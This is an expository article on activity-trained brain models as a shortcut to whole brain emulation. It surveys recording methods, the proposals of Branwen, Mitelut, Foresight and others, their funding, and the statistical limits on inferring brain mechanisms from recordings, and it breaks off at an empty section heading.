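# Brain models trained on neural activity as a shortcut to whole brain emulation

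## Brain emulation and two ways to build one

Whole brain emulation would copy an entire brain's function into a computer model, closely enough that the model does what the brain would do for the same internal reasons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the usual plan, which is to scan the structure of one particular brain in detail and turn the scan into software that behaves essentially like the original. As of early 2026, nobody had a faithful emulation of even the roundworm *C. elegans*, although biologists have had a map of its roughly 300 neurons since 1986.

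Since about 2018, some researchers have argued for a faster route that leaves out the scan. They would record a living brain's activity and its owner's behavior, then train an artificial neural network to reproduce both. The two routes start from different data and produce different kinds of model, but people call both "emulation".

Neuroscientists want to run experiments on emulations, and clinicians hope to test treatments on them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) lists two hopes held by people who work on AI safety: that emulated humans would be a path to powerful AI whose goals better fit human values, and that running them would increase the amount of trusted human thinking available during a critical period. Both hopes assume that an emulation keeps human motivations, but it could predict behavior well without keeping them.

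### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells along branching fibers. When those signals push its voltage past a threshold, it sends a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, down a longer fiber called the axon. At junctions along the axon called synapses, the spike releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to spike. Some neurons also pass current directly to their neighbors, and slower-acting chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole populations of cells respond.

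A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, with some 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex alone. A mouse has around 70 million neurons, and a fruit fly has about 140,000.

A brain's synapses and neurons also change as it works, which is how it learns and remembers. These changes are called plasticity. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for a fraction of a second, others for hours, and over days to weeks neurons grow new synapses and prune old ones. Engineers usually train an artificial network first and then use it with its connections fixed, whereas a brain keeps learning while in use. A brain model with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a new memory.

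### The wiring-based route

This route starts with a dead brain, which technicians perfuse with chemicals that hold the tissue in place, stain with heavy metals so that the cell membranes show up, and cut into sections a few tens of nanometers thick. They then photograph every section with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometers across, so each pixel has to cover only 10 to 20 nanometers of tissue. With an image every 20 nanometers, tracing one axon for a millimeter takes 50,000 images.

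Software aligns the images into a volume, traces each neuron through it and marks the synapses. Even rare tracing errors do a lot of damage, because a wrong merge fuses two cells into one and a wrong split cuts a cell off from everything past the break. People therefore have to check the tracing by hand, which can take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron, according to Schons (2026) in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Schons expects software to take over most of this work soon. Imaging is also slow. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a mouse brain would take about twenty of the fastest electron microscopes roughly four years. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes.

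The scan produces a connectome, which can't run as a simulation until a modeler gives every neuron an equation and every synapse a strength. The simplest common choice is the integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs and spikes at a threshold. Hodgkin–Huxley models are more detailed and include the ion channels that produce the spike. Electron microscopy reveals shape but very little chemistry, so the modeler has to get many of the missing values from other experiments, including recordings of living animals. The wiring-based route therefore also needs activity data, which it uses to tune the structure that the scan supplied.

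In the last step, the computer runs the simulation by updating every neuron from moment to moment, ideally with a virtual body that turns the model's outputs into movement and sends sensations back. The modeler then compares the results with recordings and behavior that weren't used to fit the model. Sandberg and Bostrom are betting that it is enough to know the brain's parts, how they connect, and the local rules by which each changes state, without understanding how the whole brain produces thought. Modelers still need some understanding beforehand to decide which details the scan must capture.

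### Recording a living brain

Everything in the activity-trained route depends on what instruments can pick up from a brain while its owner is alive and doing something. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main methods, with figures along these lines:

| Method | What it measures | Finest detail | Speed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrode arrays | Voltage next to neurons | Single neurons and single spikes | 10,000–50,000 samples per second | Dozens to a few thousand neurons near the probe |
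| Calcium imaging | Light from an engineered protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron | Single neurons, often without separate spikes | Typically 1–30 images per second | Up to about a million neurons in mouse cortex; about 80% of a larval zebrafish brain |
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Blood oxygen, which follows neural activity | About 1 cubic millimeter in high-resolution scans, or tens of thousands of neurons | An image every 1–3 seconds, of a signal that takes about 10 seconds to rise and fall | Whole brain |
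| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltage on the scalp | About 1 centimeter, or millions of neurons | 250 to over 1,000 samples per second | Mostly the outer layers of the cortex |

No recording method does well on every measure. Electrodes detect each spike, but they damage the tissue they pass through and record only nearby cells. Calcium imaging reaches far more cells, but it requires genetic modification and a window in the skull, and scattered light limits it to depths of little more than a millimeter in a mouse. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) puts the largest share of neurons recorded at single-cell resolution at about 80% for larval zebrafish, 50% for *C. elegans*, 2% for the mouse, 1% for the fruit fly and approximately zero for humans. Even small brains can be hard to record. For example, the worm's head swings so fast as it crawls that tracking software loses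 the cells.

The human figure is close to zero because calcium imaging is not an option in people. Single-neuron data come from electrodes in patients, and a high-density probe used during brain surgery records perhaps 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes. fMRI covers the whole brain but blurs activity in both space and time, so more than twenty spoken words can influence a single image. Schons estimates that sampling every human neuron 200 times a second would yield 17.2 trillion measurements per second, compared with about two million per second from the million-neuron mouse recordings, which take two images per second. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record the whole human brain at single-neuron resolution.

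Most of these methods also work best on a subject who keeps still, so the recordings available for training a model leave out much of what an animal or person normally does. The methods track electrical activity or its by-products and mostly miss neuromodulators. Fluorescent sensors exist for only a dozen or so of these hundreds of chemicals.

### The activity-trained route

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, sets out this route in its most general form. The first step is to record neural activity and behavior at the same time, along with whatever the subject is seeing or hearing. The researcher divides the brain into parcels, which can be single neurons, patches of tissue around an electrode, or the small cubes of an fMRI scan. Write w(t) for the state of all the parcels at time t, and s(t) for the input from the senses. The model then has two parts, both of them neural networks:

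w(t) = R(w(t−1), s(t−1))

behavior(t) = E(w(t))

The network R predicts the next brain state from the previous one, and E computes behavior from the brain state. Training works much as it does for a language model that learns to predict the next word. An algorithm compares the network's prediction with what the brain did, then slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Researchers then test the network on recordings kept out of training, which is called held-out prediction.

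To turn this predictor into something that acts, its builders would disconnect it from the recordings. Each state that R predicts would become the input for its next prediction, E would drive a robot or a simulated body, and the body's sensors would supply s. This is a harder test than training, where each prediction can start from a real brain state. A free-running model starts from its own last prediction, so a small error at one step feeds into the next.

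No part of R has to correspond to a synapse. Its weights are whatever numbers reproduce the recordings, and its architecture need not resemble a brain's. The method is attractive because it requires neither a scan nor equations describing each type of cell. However, the model's equations also have no separate variable for plasticity. If an animal's synapses change during the experiment, the model can capture this change only through its effects on activity and behavior.

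It is still unclear how fine the recording must be. Mitelut expects accuracy to improve with more data and smaller parcels, and doubts that current fMRI data alone would give a perfect emulator, but sees no barrier in principle. Mitelut calculates that recording 128 parcels in each of fifteen rodents, 1,000 times a second for two years, would produce on the order of 100 trillion data points, about the estimated size of GPT-4's training set. That count overstates how much there is to learn from the recordings, because two samples of the same patch of brain taken a millisecond apart are often nearly identical.

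A model of mouse visual cortex that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 gives an idea of how much of this plan exists. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Wang's team trained it on 900 minutes of calcium imaging from 67,000 neurons, recorded while mice watched natural movies. One part of the network uses the movie and the pupil's position to compute what reached the retina. Another part takes in behavior such as running speed, and a shared core feeds readouts that predict each neuron's activity. The team trained the core on eight mice, and for a new mouse they could keep it fixed and retrain only the parts around it. The model covers part of one brain system and takes behavior as an input, whereas driving a body would require behavior as an output.

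### Three definitions of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom define whole brain emulation as one-to-one modeling of the brain's function. All the relevant properties of the brain exist in the model, while a mere simulation has only some of them. They make the difference exact in a footnote. Suppose a system has an internal state x, receives inputs I and produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

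A second system, with state X and its own rules F and G, simulates the first if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of the states. Without that condition, the outputs might match only because someone picked a convenient G. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even an excellent copy would eventually drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting a model whose errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

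Their definition does not specify which properties are relevant. They list eleven levels of detail, from abstract information processing down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most experts thought the necessary level was between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside cells. They also distinguish a generic emulation, which shows the full range of behavior and learning typical of a species, from an individual one, which retains most of the memories and skills of a particular brain.

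In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require an emulation to match a brain's biological components and its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Their minimum requirements are nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, and activity at the speed of spikes. To show why matching outputs is not enough, they imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

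Mitelut defines a complete emulator as a model whose outputs are indistinguishable from the behavior and conscious states of the organism it models. The definition doesn't require an account of the mechanism, but the emulator must also model neural activity, so a chatbot that imitates a person's conversation would not count. Mitelut theorizes that a network that predicts this activity well enough implicitly captures the brain's causal structure.

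Suppose a network with no connectome predicted a mouse's brain activity and behavior correctly in every test anyone could devise. Mitelut would call it an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues would call it a simulation, because they require a connectome. Sandberg and Bostrom's answer would depend on whether the network had learned the mouse brain's own rule or a different one that gave the same outputs.

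## Who proposed training on brain activity, and what they proposed

The idea of training a network on brain recordings began as a way to improve AI. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, described it in *WBE and DRL* (2018) and credited it to a Reddit user called starspawn0, who had posted about it a year earlier. Branwen said explicitly that the result would not be an emulation. Over the next few years, other people took up much the same method for more ambitious goals, and by 2023 some of them wanted to upload a mouse.

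### Brain data as a training signal

Branwen proposed a "middle way" between two extremes, in which brain recordings serve as extra training data for an otherwise ordinary network. At the time, most AI researchers trained their networks from scratch, with architectures that owed little to biology. People interested in whole brain emulation mostly assumed they would have to copy nearly every neuron of one person.

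Eye tracking is the simplest case. Researchers record where people look while they drive or play a video game, then train an image network to predict those points, so that it doesn't have to learn from scratch which parts of a scene matter. EEG from listeners could act as an extra description of a piece of music. With fMRI, training could penalize a network whenever its activity differs from the brain activity of a person looking at the same picture. Branwen also suggested using brain responses in place of labels for things people struggle to put into words, such as moral judgments or a feeling of safety.

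Most of the proposals in this area fit one formula:

training error = error on the output + λ × error on the brain recordings

λ sets how much weight the recordings get, and at zero they are ignored. In Branwen's version, the output is usually the answer to a task, such as naming what is in a picture, and the brain data only steers the network toward a more human way of finding that answer. In most later proposals, the output is the subject's own behavior.

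Branwen thought a network trained this way could plausibly reach human-level AI long before anyone finished a whole brain emulation, because it would avoid the work of scanning and simulating a brain. There was little evidence for this. Branwen listed about twenty early studies, including one in which Klerke and colleagues (2016) improved a program for shortening sentences by also training it to predict readers' gaze. But Branwen conceded that these methods did not necessarily beat the best alternatives, and suspected that training on much larger amounts of ordinary data would usually work better. This has held up so far, since the language models that came to dominate AI learned mainly from text.

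Some researchers still pursue the middle way through "brain-tuning", which means further training a finished language model on recordings of people's brain activity. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* reports early evidence that this makes the models more similar to the brain. The researchers want a better stand-in for the brain in experiments and aren't trying to copy any particular person's brain.

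### What language models seemed to show

*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued for going further ("ems" are emulated people). Language models behave in fairly human ways even though their architecture is nothing like a brain's. The poster concluded that neural networks are flexible enough for human-like thinking, so nobody has to rebuild a brain from its parts, which the poster considered hopeless anyway.

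The post ranks ways of acquiring intelligence by difficulty. Learning by trial and error in a simulated world is the hardest, because the learner has to discover both how the world works and how to act in it. Imitating humans is easier, and language models do this when they learn from text. Distillation, in which engineers train a small network (the student) to copy a large one (the teacher), should be easier still. The student learns from the activity inside the teacher as well as from its answers, so each example gives it far more information.

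The poster wanted to use people as the teacher. Volunteers would have electrodes implanted, and the experimenters might add gaze tracking and fMRI. The poster guessed that an EEG cap would be too little and 100,000 fibers per person from Neuralink, a brain-implant company, would be too many, and leaned toward electrodes that barely penetrate the brain or don't penetrate it at all. The student would be a set of connected modules that follow the brain's large-scale layout, plus some extra modules that connect to everything and work at different speeds. It might have no long-term memory, but the poster thought it would still be very useful.

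Distillation normally assumes complete access to the teacher, including the ability to calculate how each internal value affects the output. A brain allows neither, a difficulty the poster partly acknowledged. The poster therefore suggested a cheap experiment with no implants, which would use an artificial network as the teacher, reduce its internal activity to a smaller set of noisy numbers, and test whether a student could still learn from them. If this failed with an artificial teacher, it would be hard to see why electrodes in a brain should do better.

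Other people were struck by how similar the training data looked, since a brain recording, like a text, is a long sequence with a next piece to predict. Language models had also succeeded without a full theory of language, which raised hopes that brain models could succeed without a full theory of the brain. *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a podcast episode from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, introduces Andreas Tolias's digital twin of mouse visual cortex as using the same kind of algorithm that powers ChatGPT, but trained on recordings from mice watching *Mad Max* and other films instead of on text. A digital twin is a model that researchers fit to one subject, or one part of a brain, so that they can experiment on the model.

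The comparison makes brain data look more suitable for training than it is. Text is plentiful and comes in one format. Branwen pointed out in a later essay, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, that brain data usually comes as one type per subject: the single-neuron recording is from one mouse, the EEG from a second and the connectome slices from a third, and some regions are nearly blank in every dataset. Also, if a network with an architecture very unlike the brain's can write like a person, then writing like a person is weak evidence that a network works like one inside. Language models give some reason to think that training can match behavior, but much less reason to think that it would reproduce the causes of that behavior, as the strict definition of emulation requires.

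### Uploading a mouse

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss whether whole brain emulation could arrive soon enough to make AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarizes the projects they drafted in groups, one of which was Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads. Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads* (2023) lists Branwen, the independent researcher Jacob Cannell, Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety and a potential funder among the people interested in the project.

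The group wanted to record a mouse's entire life on video and audio. Software would then work backward from the recordings to an artificial neural network that could have produced the mouse's behavior. The network would be differentiable, which means the software can calculate how a small change to any weight would alter the predicted behavior, and therefore which way to adjust that weight. The finished network would control a virtual twin of the mouse. To check the twin, the group would compare its reactions with those of the real mouse, by then two years old, on tasks new to both. They would also scan the mouse's connectome. They estimated the cost at around $10 million.

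As the summaries describe it, the plan includes no recording of brain activity, so λ is zero in the formula above and the network has to learn everything about the mouse's brain from the mouse's behavior. The scan supplies the missing information about the inside of the brain, but a connectome alone doesn't show whether two systems function alike, and the new tasks are a clearer test of that. At the same workshop, Niccolò Zanichelli, who later co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* reports, doubted that either static wiring maps or recordings from brain implants would allow a detailed reconstruction of a human brain.

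"Lo-fi" became the usual name for this family of ideas. By Foresight's second workshop, which sixty people attended in Berkeley in May 2024, the term covered behavior, neural recordings and deep learning, combined to make a good-enough model of a brain. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, summarizes three talks that show how much the plans differed:

- Catalin Mitelut planned to try the emulator scheme from the previous section on rodents moving freely in an open enclosure, using recordings of their electrical activity and behavior. Mitelut was especially interested in spontaneous activity, which arises without an obvious stimulus and may help explain how animals start actions on their own.
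- Aurelia Song of Nectome described two options. In one, a network learns from fMRI scans in the way that a video model learns from film. In the other, it models the connections between neurons. Song expected a combination to give the most accurate emulation.
- Patrick Mineault of the AI institute Mila wanted to pool recordings from many animals into a neural foundation model, which researchers train on many subjects and then adapt to new ones. Two animals have no neurons in common, so the model would translate each animal's activity into a shared set of variables. Mineault's main goal was "virtual neuroscience": in a model, an experimenter can see every internal state, repeat a trial exactly and remove any part to learn what it does.

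In another talk, Mitelut proposed starting with models of behavior and judging them by a kind of Turing test, in which a model would have to pass for the animal it imitates. Mitelut had already begun recording rodents at New York University for weeks at a time.

The 2024 workshop's lo-fi group, which included Mitelut and Cannell, wanted to find out how a model's quality depends on the detail of the recordings. They also wanted to judge models by causal interventions as well as by whether they predict behavior. Rao lists the risks that participants saw in the approach, including a lack of data and the difficulty of covering every situation in which the model would have to behave correctly.

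### Adding a body

Mineault was also the first author of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a technical roadmap that proposes "embodied digital twins". These would model human behavior, bodies and brain activity at a coarse level, without necessarily reproducing the underlying circuits. Builders could start from an existing model of the senses, then train a controller to predict recorded brain activity and behavior. They would then train the controller further in a virtual body in a simulated world.

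That last stage may be necessary, because no set of recordings covers everything a body can do. But a controller that has practiced in a simulator has learned partly from a person and partly from the simulator's rewards. If the two conflict, the extra training could make the model more capable but less like the person.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a later research roadmap, also calls for embodied digital twins, but bases them on connectomes and says they need circuit-level understanding as well as an accurate model of the body. "Embodied digital twin" can therefore now refer to a model that starts from neural activity or one that starts from wiring.

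### An average brain or a particular one

Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between generic and individual emulations is important for activity-trained models, because pooling subjects gives builders more data but blurs the differences between individuals. In the simplest kind of pooling, a network is trained to predict responses from what each subject saw, with no input identifying the subject. If training minimizes squared error, the best prediction is the mean response, which can be one that no subject produces. For example, if half the subjects look at the left side of a picture and half at the right, the best prediction is the middle, where nobody looked.

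Branwen at first described the goal as imitating an average brain, but went on to suggest something better, based on a method called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). The method looks for starting weights θ that a little training can adapt to any subject:

choose θ to minimize the sum, over all subjects i, of Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

Here Lᵢ is the error on subject i's recordings, and the expression in parentheses is the starting weights after one small training step of size α on that subject. The starting weights only have to be close to weights that fit each subject, even if they don't fit anyone well themselves. Branwen hoped the network would capture the general algorithm that all human brains run, each in a slightly different way.

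*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* proposes copying an individual by adapting a good general model. An AUNN is a network that receives a position in a dataset and learns to output the data at that position. Branwen would also give it labels for the brain region and the subject, so that one network could learn from thousands of incomplete datasets. The regions would exchange compressed summaries of their activity. During training, each region would have to reproduce its own data, and together they would have to produce the right whole-brain measurements, such as EEG, fMRI or even the person's IQ and personality scores. Branwen admits to "furiously handwaving" here, because software can't easily trace an error in a personality score back to the weights that caused it.

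To upload someone, the builders would collect whatever whole-brain data they could about that person, then repeatedly scan the regions where the model's predictions were most uncertain until the money ran out. As the general model improved, each new person would require less scanning. Builders could also replace regions one at a time with more realistic simulations. This hybrid scheme would use activity data to reduce the amount of wiring they have to map.

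The proposal depends on people being very similar. Branwen suggests that people differ by only a few million letters of DNA and "a few megabytes of personal history", compared with gigabytes of information in the brain as a whole. The evidence comes mostly from artificial networks. Two networks with no weights in common can turn out to be nearly the same after their units are relabeled, and image generators can learn a new subject from a handful of examples. None of this evidence measures how much two human brains differ. The few megabytes would also include the person's memories, which might be the hardest part to find.

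At the 2023 workshop, Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey proposed a similar two-step plan, first growing a standard brain in simulation from a single precursor cell, then using EEG and other data to adjust it to an individual. The visual cortex model by Wang and colleagues already follows the two steps on a small scale, with a shared core and outer parts that are refitted to an individual's neurons. This is still far from copying an individual's memories.

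Other proposals are vaguer about whom they would copy. The LessWrong poster describes the results as basically copies of the volunteers, but doesn't explain how to keep the copies separate if one model learns from many people. The phrase "digital twin of the human brain", now common in announcements, is even less clear, since a twin should have one original and the phrase doesn't specify whose brain that is.

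### Which projects got money

Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads came sixth of eight in the vote at the 2023 workshop. Foresight Institute gave grants only to the top three projects, of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Later that year, Foresight launched a grant program for AI safety that explicitly welcomed lo-fi uploading, which it hoped could arrive early enough to reduce the risk from unaligned AI. Mitelut received one of these grants to model rodent behavior and build artificial agents from the data. Foresight has continued to invite proposals for lo-fi emulations that simulate human-like thinking "without full structural fidelity".

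Foresight also announced in 2024 that it would launch a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain. Rao reports that the rules, advisory board and application process were to follow within months, and that Foresight was developing a separate $20 million proposal for grants and a grand prize. As of December 2026, there was no public sign that the mouse prize had opened.

At least one company, the British startup Netholabs, has taken up the idea. It records animals' brains and behavior over long periods, and according to a directory entry, its ultimate goal is to find scaling laws for whole brain emulation and human uploading. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data or computing power. As of August 2026, Netholabs presented its neural foundation models on its own website as a route to more efficient AI and more capable robots.

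Human brain projects that don't promise uploads have received larger sums. In July 2026, the Rothschild Hospital Foundation announced that the budget of a Meta-funded program had grown to $15 million (*The Digital Brain Project*, 2026). Nine teams, chosen from 58 applicants, will each receive up to $500,000 to record people playing games and solving problems inside brain scanners. The organizers will publish the anonymized data and use it to train an open model that predicts how a human brain responds to new stimuli.

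Stanford announced a separate Digital Brain Project in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. The donors are the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, and Stanford would not disclose the amount. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), participants in the first of ten campaigns watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. They do this in a high-field MRI scanner, which better shows where activity occurs, and separately in a device that detects the brain's magnetic fields, which better shows when. With so many hours per person, researchers could probably fit models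 to individual participants, but the stated goal is a single integrated model. The Transmitter notes that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science.

The table compares the main proposals and the two large human projects.

| Proposal | What to record | How the model learns | Whose brain | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle way (*WBE and DRL*) | Gaze, EEG, fMRI | Performs a task while matching brain data | An average or generic human | Related work on brain-tuning |
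| Distilling humans (*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*) | Implanted electrodes, possibly gaze and fMRI | Copies behavior and internal activity | The volunteers, though many people might share one model | Proposal only |
| Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads (Foresight Institute) | Lifelong video and audio, then a connectome scan | Reproduces behavior | One mouse | No workshop grant |
| Modular uploads (*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*) | Every available type of brain data, plus selective scans | Learns from many people, then adapts to one | A particular person | Proposal only |
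| Rodent emulator (Mitelut) | Electrical activity and behavior | Predicts both | The recorded animals | Foresight grant for behavior models |
| Virtual neuroscience (Mineault, in Rao) | Neural recordings from many animals | Maps animals onto shared variables | Generic, adaptable to individuals | Active research field |
| fMRI plus connectome (Song, in Rao) | fMRI and wiring | Combines a video-style model with a wiring model | Not specified | Workshop talk |
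| Embodied digital twins (*NeuroAI for AI Safety*) | Brain activity and behavior | Predicts both, then practices in a virtual body | Humans, with no individual specified | Later roadmap bases them on connectomes |
| Digital Brain Project (Rothschild Hospital Foundation) | MRI or magnetic recordings during games and problem-solving | Predicts brain responses | Generic human | $15 million; nine teams selected |
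| Stanford Digital Brain Project (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute) | High-field MRI and magnetic recordings | Predicts brain activity | Generic human, from about 100 people | Announced November 2026 |

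## Whether activity and behavior determine the brain that produced them

Most of these proposals assume that a network which predicts a brain's activity and behavior well enough must have captured whatever caused them. Mitelut has built this assumption into a theory called emulator theory. The main objection is that quite different brains could produce the same recordings. How serious this objection is depends on what the recordings contain and what people want from the finished model.

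### Emulator theory

Neuroscientists who want to explain behavior usually look for equations that describe how neurons' states change and how those states move the body. Mitelut lists three assumptions behind this search: that people can eventually write the equations down, that the equations describe mechanisms without which the behavior could not happen, and that finding them takes data from single neurons or something smaller. Emulator theory drops all three. It keeps the two learned networks described earlier, R for updating the brain state w and E for computing behavior from it, and adds a second readout for conscious states:

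reported conscious state(t) = E_c(w(t))

E_c learns from what subjects report about their experience. Rodents can't report anything, but Mitelut would accept other labels for conscious states.

Mitelut defines an emulator's capacity as its accuracy on held-out data. A sketch in the paper shows hypothetical curves for behavior and neural activity, with capacity rising as the parcels get smaller, and hypothetical thresholds for perfect behavior and conscious states. Mitelut also appeals to the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. A suitable R therefore exists if the brain's next state is such a function of the recorded state. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find R from a realistic amount of data, or that R will be accurate for inputs outside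 that range.

The central conjecture is that behavior and conscious states depend only on the sequence of neural states, not on what caused those states. If so, a device outside the brain could produce the same behavior and experience by putting the neurons through the same sequence.

### What brain stimulation can show

Mitelut's evidence comes from experiments that trigger behavior or experience artificially. Surgeons have produced emotions, visual images, speech and a desire to act by applying current to the brains of awake patients. When researchers used light to switch on selected neurons in the visual system of mice, the mice behaved as if they had seen something. Others reactivated cells that had been active during a positive experience, and the mice behaved as if their mood had improved. Because the stimulation is often crude, Mitelut thinks a model may not need to be accurate down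 to the synapse.

These results show that a behavior can start in more than one way, but in every case the rest of the brain was still there. The current that makes a patient speak doesn't specify which muscles to move or in what order. The patient's own circuits determine that. A model lacks such circuits unless training has produced something equivalent, and whether it does is in dispute. Crude stimulation may work because the brain's wiring can turn it into an organized response.

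Mitelut also offers thought experiments. In one, an experimenter cuts all the natural inputs to a small circuit and replaces them with artificial ones that have the same timing. The neurons fire exactly as before, and nothing inside the circuit could reveal the switch. Another uses a causal diagram in which two brain states, S₁ and S₂, are together enough to produce a conscious state C, and have causes of their own, P₁ and P₂. In statistical notation:

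C ⊥ (P₁, P₂) | (S₁, S₂)

Once S₁ and S₂ are fixed, P₁ and P₂ add no information about C. An outside device could therefore replace P₁ and P₂.

This follows from the diagram, but it isn't enough for an emulator, because the artificial inputs reproduce a sequence that is already known. If the subject sees something different halfway through, the device has to compute what the brain would have done next, which requires the brain's rule as well as a record of its states. Also, S₁ and S₂ are states of real neurons, whereas an emulator's w may contain one average for thousands of neurons, and many different firing patterns can have the same average.

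The conjecture also creates a difficulty for the method, because if many causal paths can lead to the same neural states, a recording of those states isn't enough to determine which path the brain took. This might not matter to someone who wants only the right behavior, but Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation requires the model to follow the brain's own rule.

### How much information the token counts represent

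Mitelut claims that practical laboratory experiments can supply enough data, and supports this with the comparison to GPT-4 described earlier. Engineers measure a language model's training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Mitelut counts every sample from every parcel as one token:

15 rodents × 128 parcels × 1,000 samples per second × 63 million seconds ≈ 121 trillion

Mitelut rounds this to 100 trillion. Rao reports that at Foresight's 2024 workshop, Patrick Mineault suggested that close to the right amount of data might already exist, with about a million hours of neural recordings corresponding to a trillion tokens. That is about 280 tokens per second of recording, while Mitelut allows 128,000 per second for each animal. At Mineault's rate, Mitelut's fifteen rodents would produce about 0.26 trillion tokens, 460 times fewer than at Mitelut's rate.

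Both counts are valid, because a token is whatever unit a modeler chooses to feed into the network. Sampling ten times as fast would produce ten times as many tokens from the same animals doing the same things, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much a network could learn.

The loss from correlated samples is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each sample has correlation ρ with the one before, and the correlation fades by the same factor at every further step. For estimating an average, n samples are then worth about

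n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.99, a thousand samples are worth about five. Parcels overlap too. If every pair among k parcels has correlation r, together they are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent parcels, so 128 parcels with a correlation of only 0.1 are worth about nine. Applying both corrections reduces 121 trillion samples to about 44 billion.

The correlations in this example are invented. The formulas apply to averages, and fast sampling is more useful for learning which neuron fired first. But the example shows that modest overlap can reduce the effective size of a dataset more than a thousandfold.

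The variety of the recorded activity also matters. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) describes a simulation in which a few strongly connected "command" neurons often made the whole network fire together. The researchers could no longer infer the connections correctly, even the weak ones, because the network rarely produced the varied patterns needed to distinguish one connection from another. A rodent that spends two years in the same enclosure poses a similar problem, since much of the recording will show it repeatedly sleeping, eating and walking around.

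### Two models that fit the same data

More data wouldn't help if two different causes produced exactly the same data. Suppose an experimenter records two neurons, A and B, and expresses their activity as deviations from the average, scaled so that each has a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.8. In model 1, A drives B:

B = 0.8A + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36

In model 2, the two neurons have no connection. A third neuron, C, which nobody recorded, drives both:

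A = √0.8 × C + noise

B = √0.8 × C + separate noise, where C has variance 1 and each noise term has variance 0.2

Both models give A and B variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If C and all the noise are normally distributed, the models also agree on every other statistic of A and B, so no held-out recording, however long, could distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when the experimenter controls A.

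| | Model 1: A drives B | Model 2: C drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A and of B | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average B when A happens to be 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average B when the experimenter sets A to 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

When A reaches 2 on its own in model 2, C is probably high, so B is probably high too. When the experimenter forces A to 2, C is unaffected and B still averages zero. A network trained only on the recordings would learn to predict a B of 1.6 from an A of 2, but whether that prediction holds under stimulation cannot be checked from the recordings. Clinicians who want to test treatments on a model need to answer this kind of question. The difference could also appear without an experimenter, for example if a drug or a new environment silenced C.

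Mitelut partly anticipates this problem, arguing that even an excellent copy of a brain would eventually drift from the original, so measurements could not statistically distinguish a sufficiently accurate emulator from a model built on the true mechanism. In the example, this is right for undisturbed recordings but wrong once someone sets A. Mitelut could reply that a model that fails under stimulation isn't sufficiently accurate. But if accuracy has to cover every possible intervention, the theory becomes true almost by definition and no longer explains why ordinary recordings should be enough to produce such a model.

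The same thing can happen when the true rule is simple and nothing is hidden. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe networks that other researchers trained on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics problems, which suggests that they had learned regularities of orbits rather than the laws behind them. Serre and Pavlick accept that a model would be useful as a simulator if nobody could tell its output from a subject's brain activity, but say this would not by itself explain the mechanism.

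*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tests whether models trained on a single neuron's current and voltage can recover the hidden states and dynamics of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Adding more data on the current made the fitted descriptions of the hidden states vary less, but did not show that any of them had recovered the dynamics.

### When activity does reveal wiring

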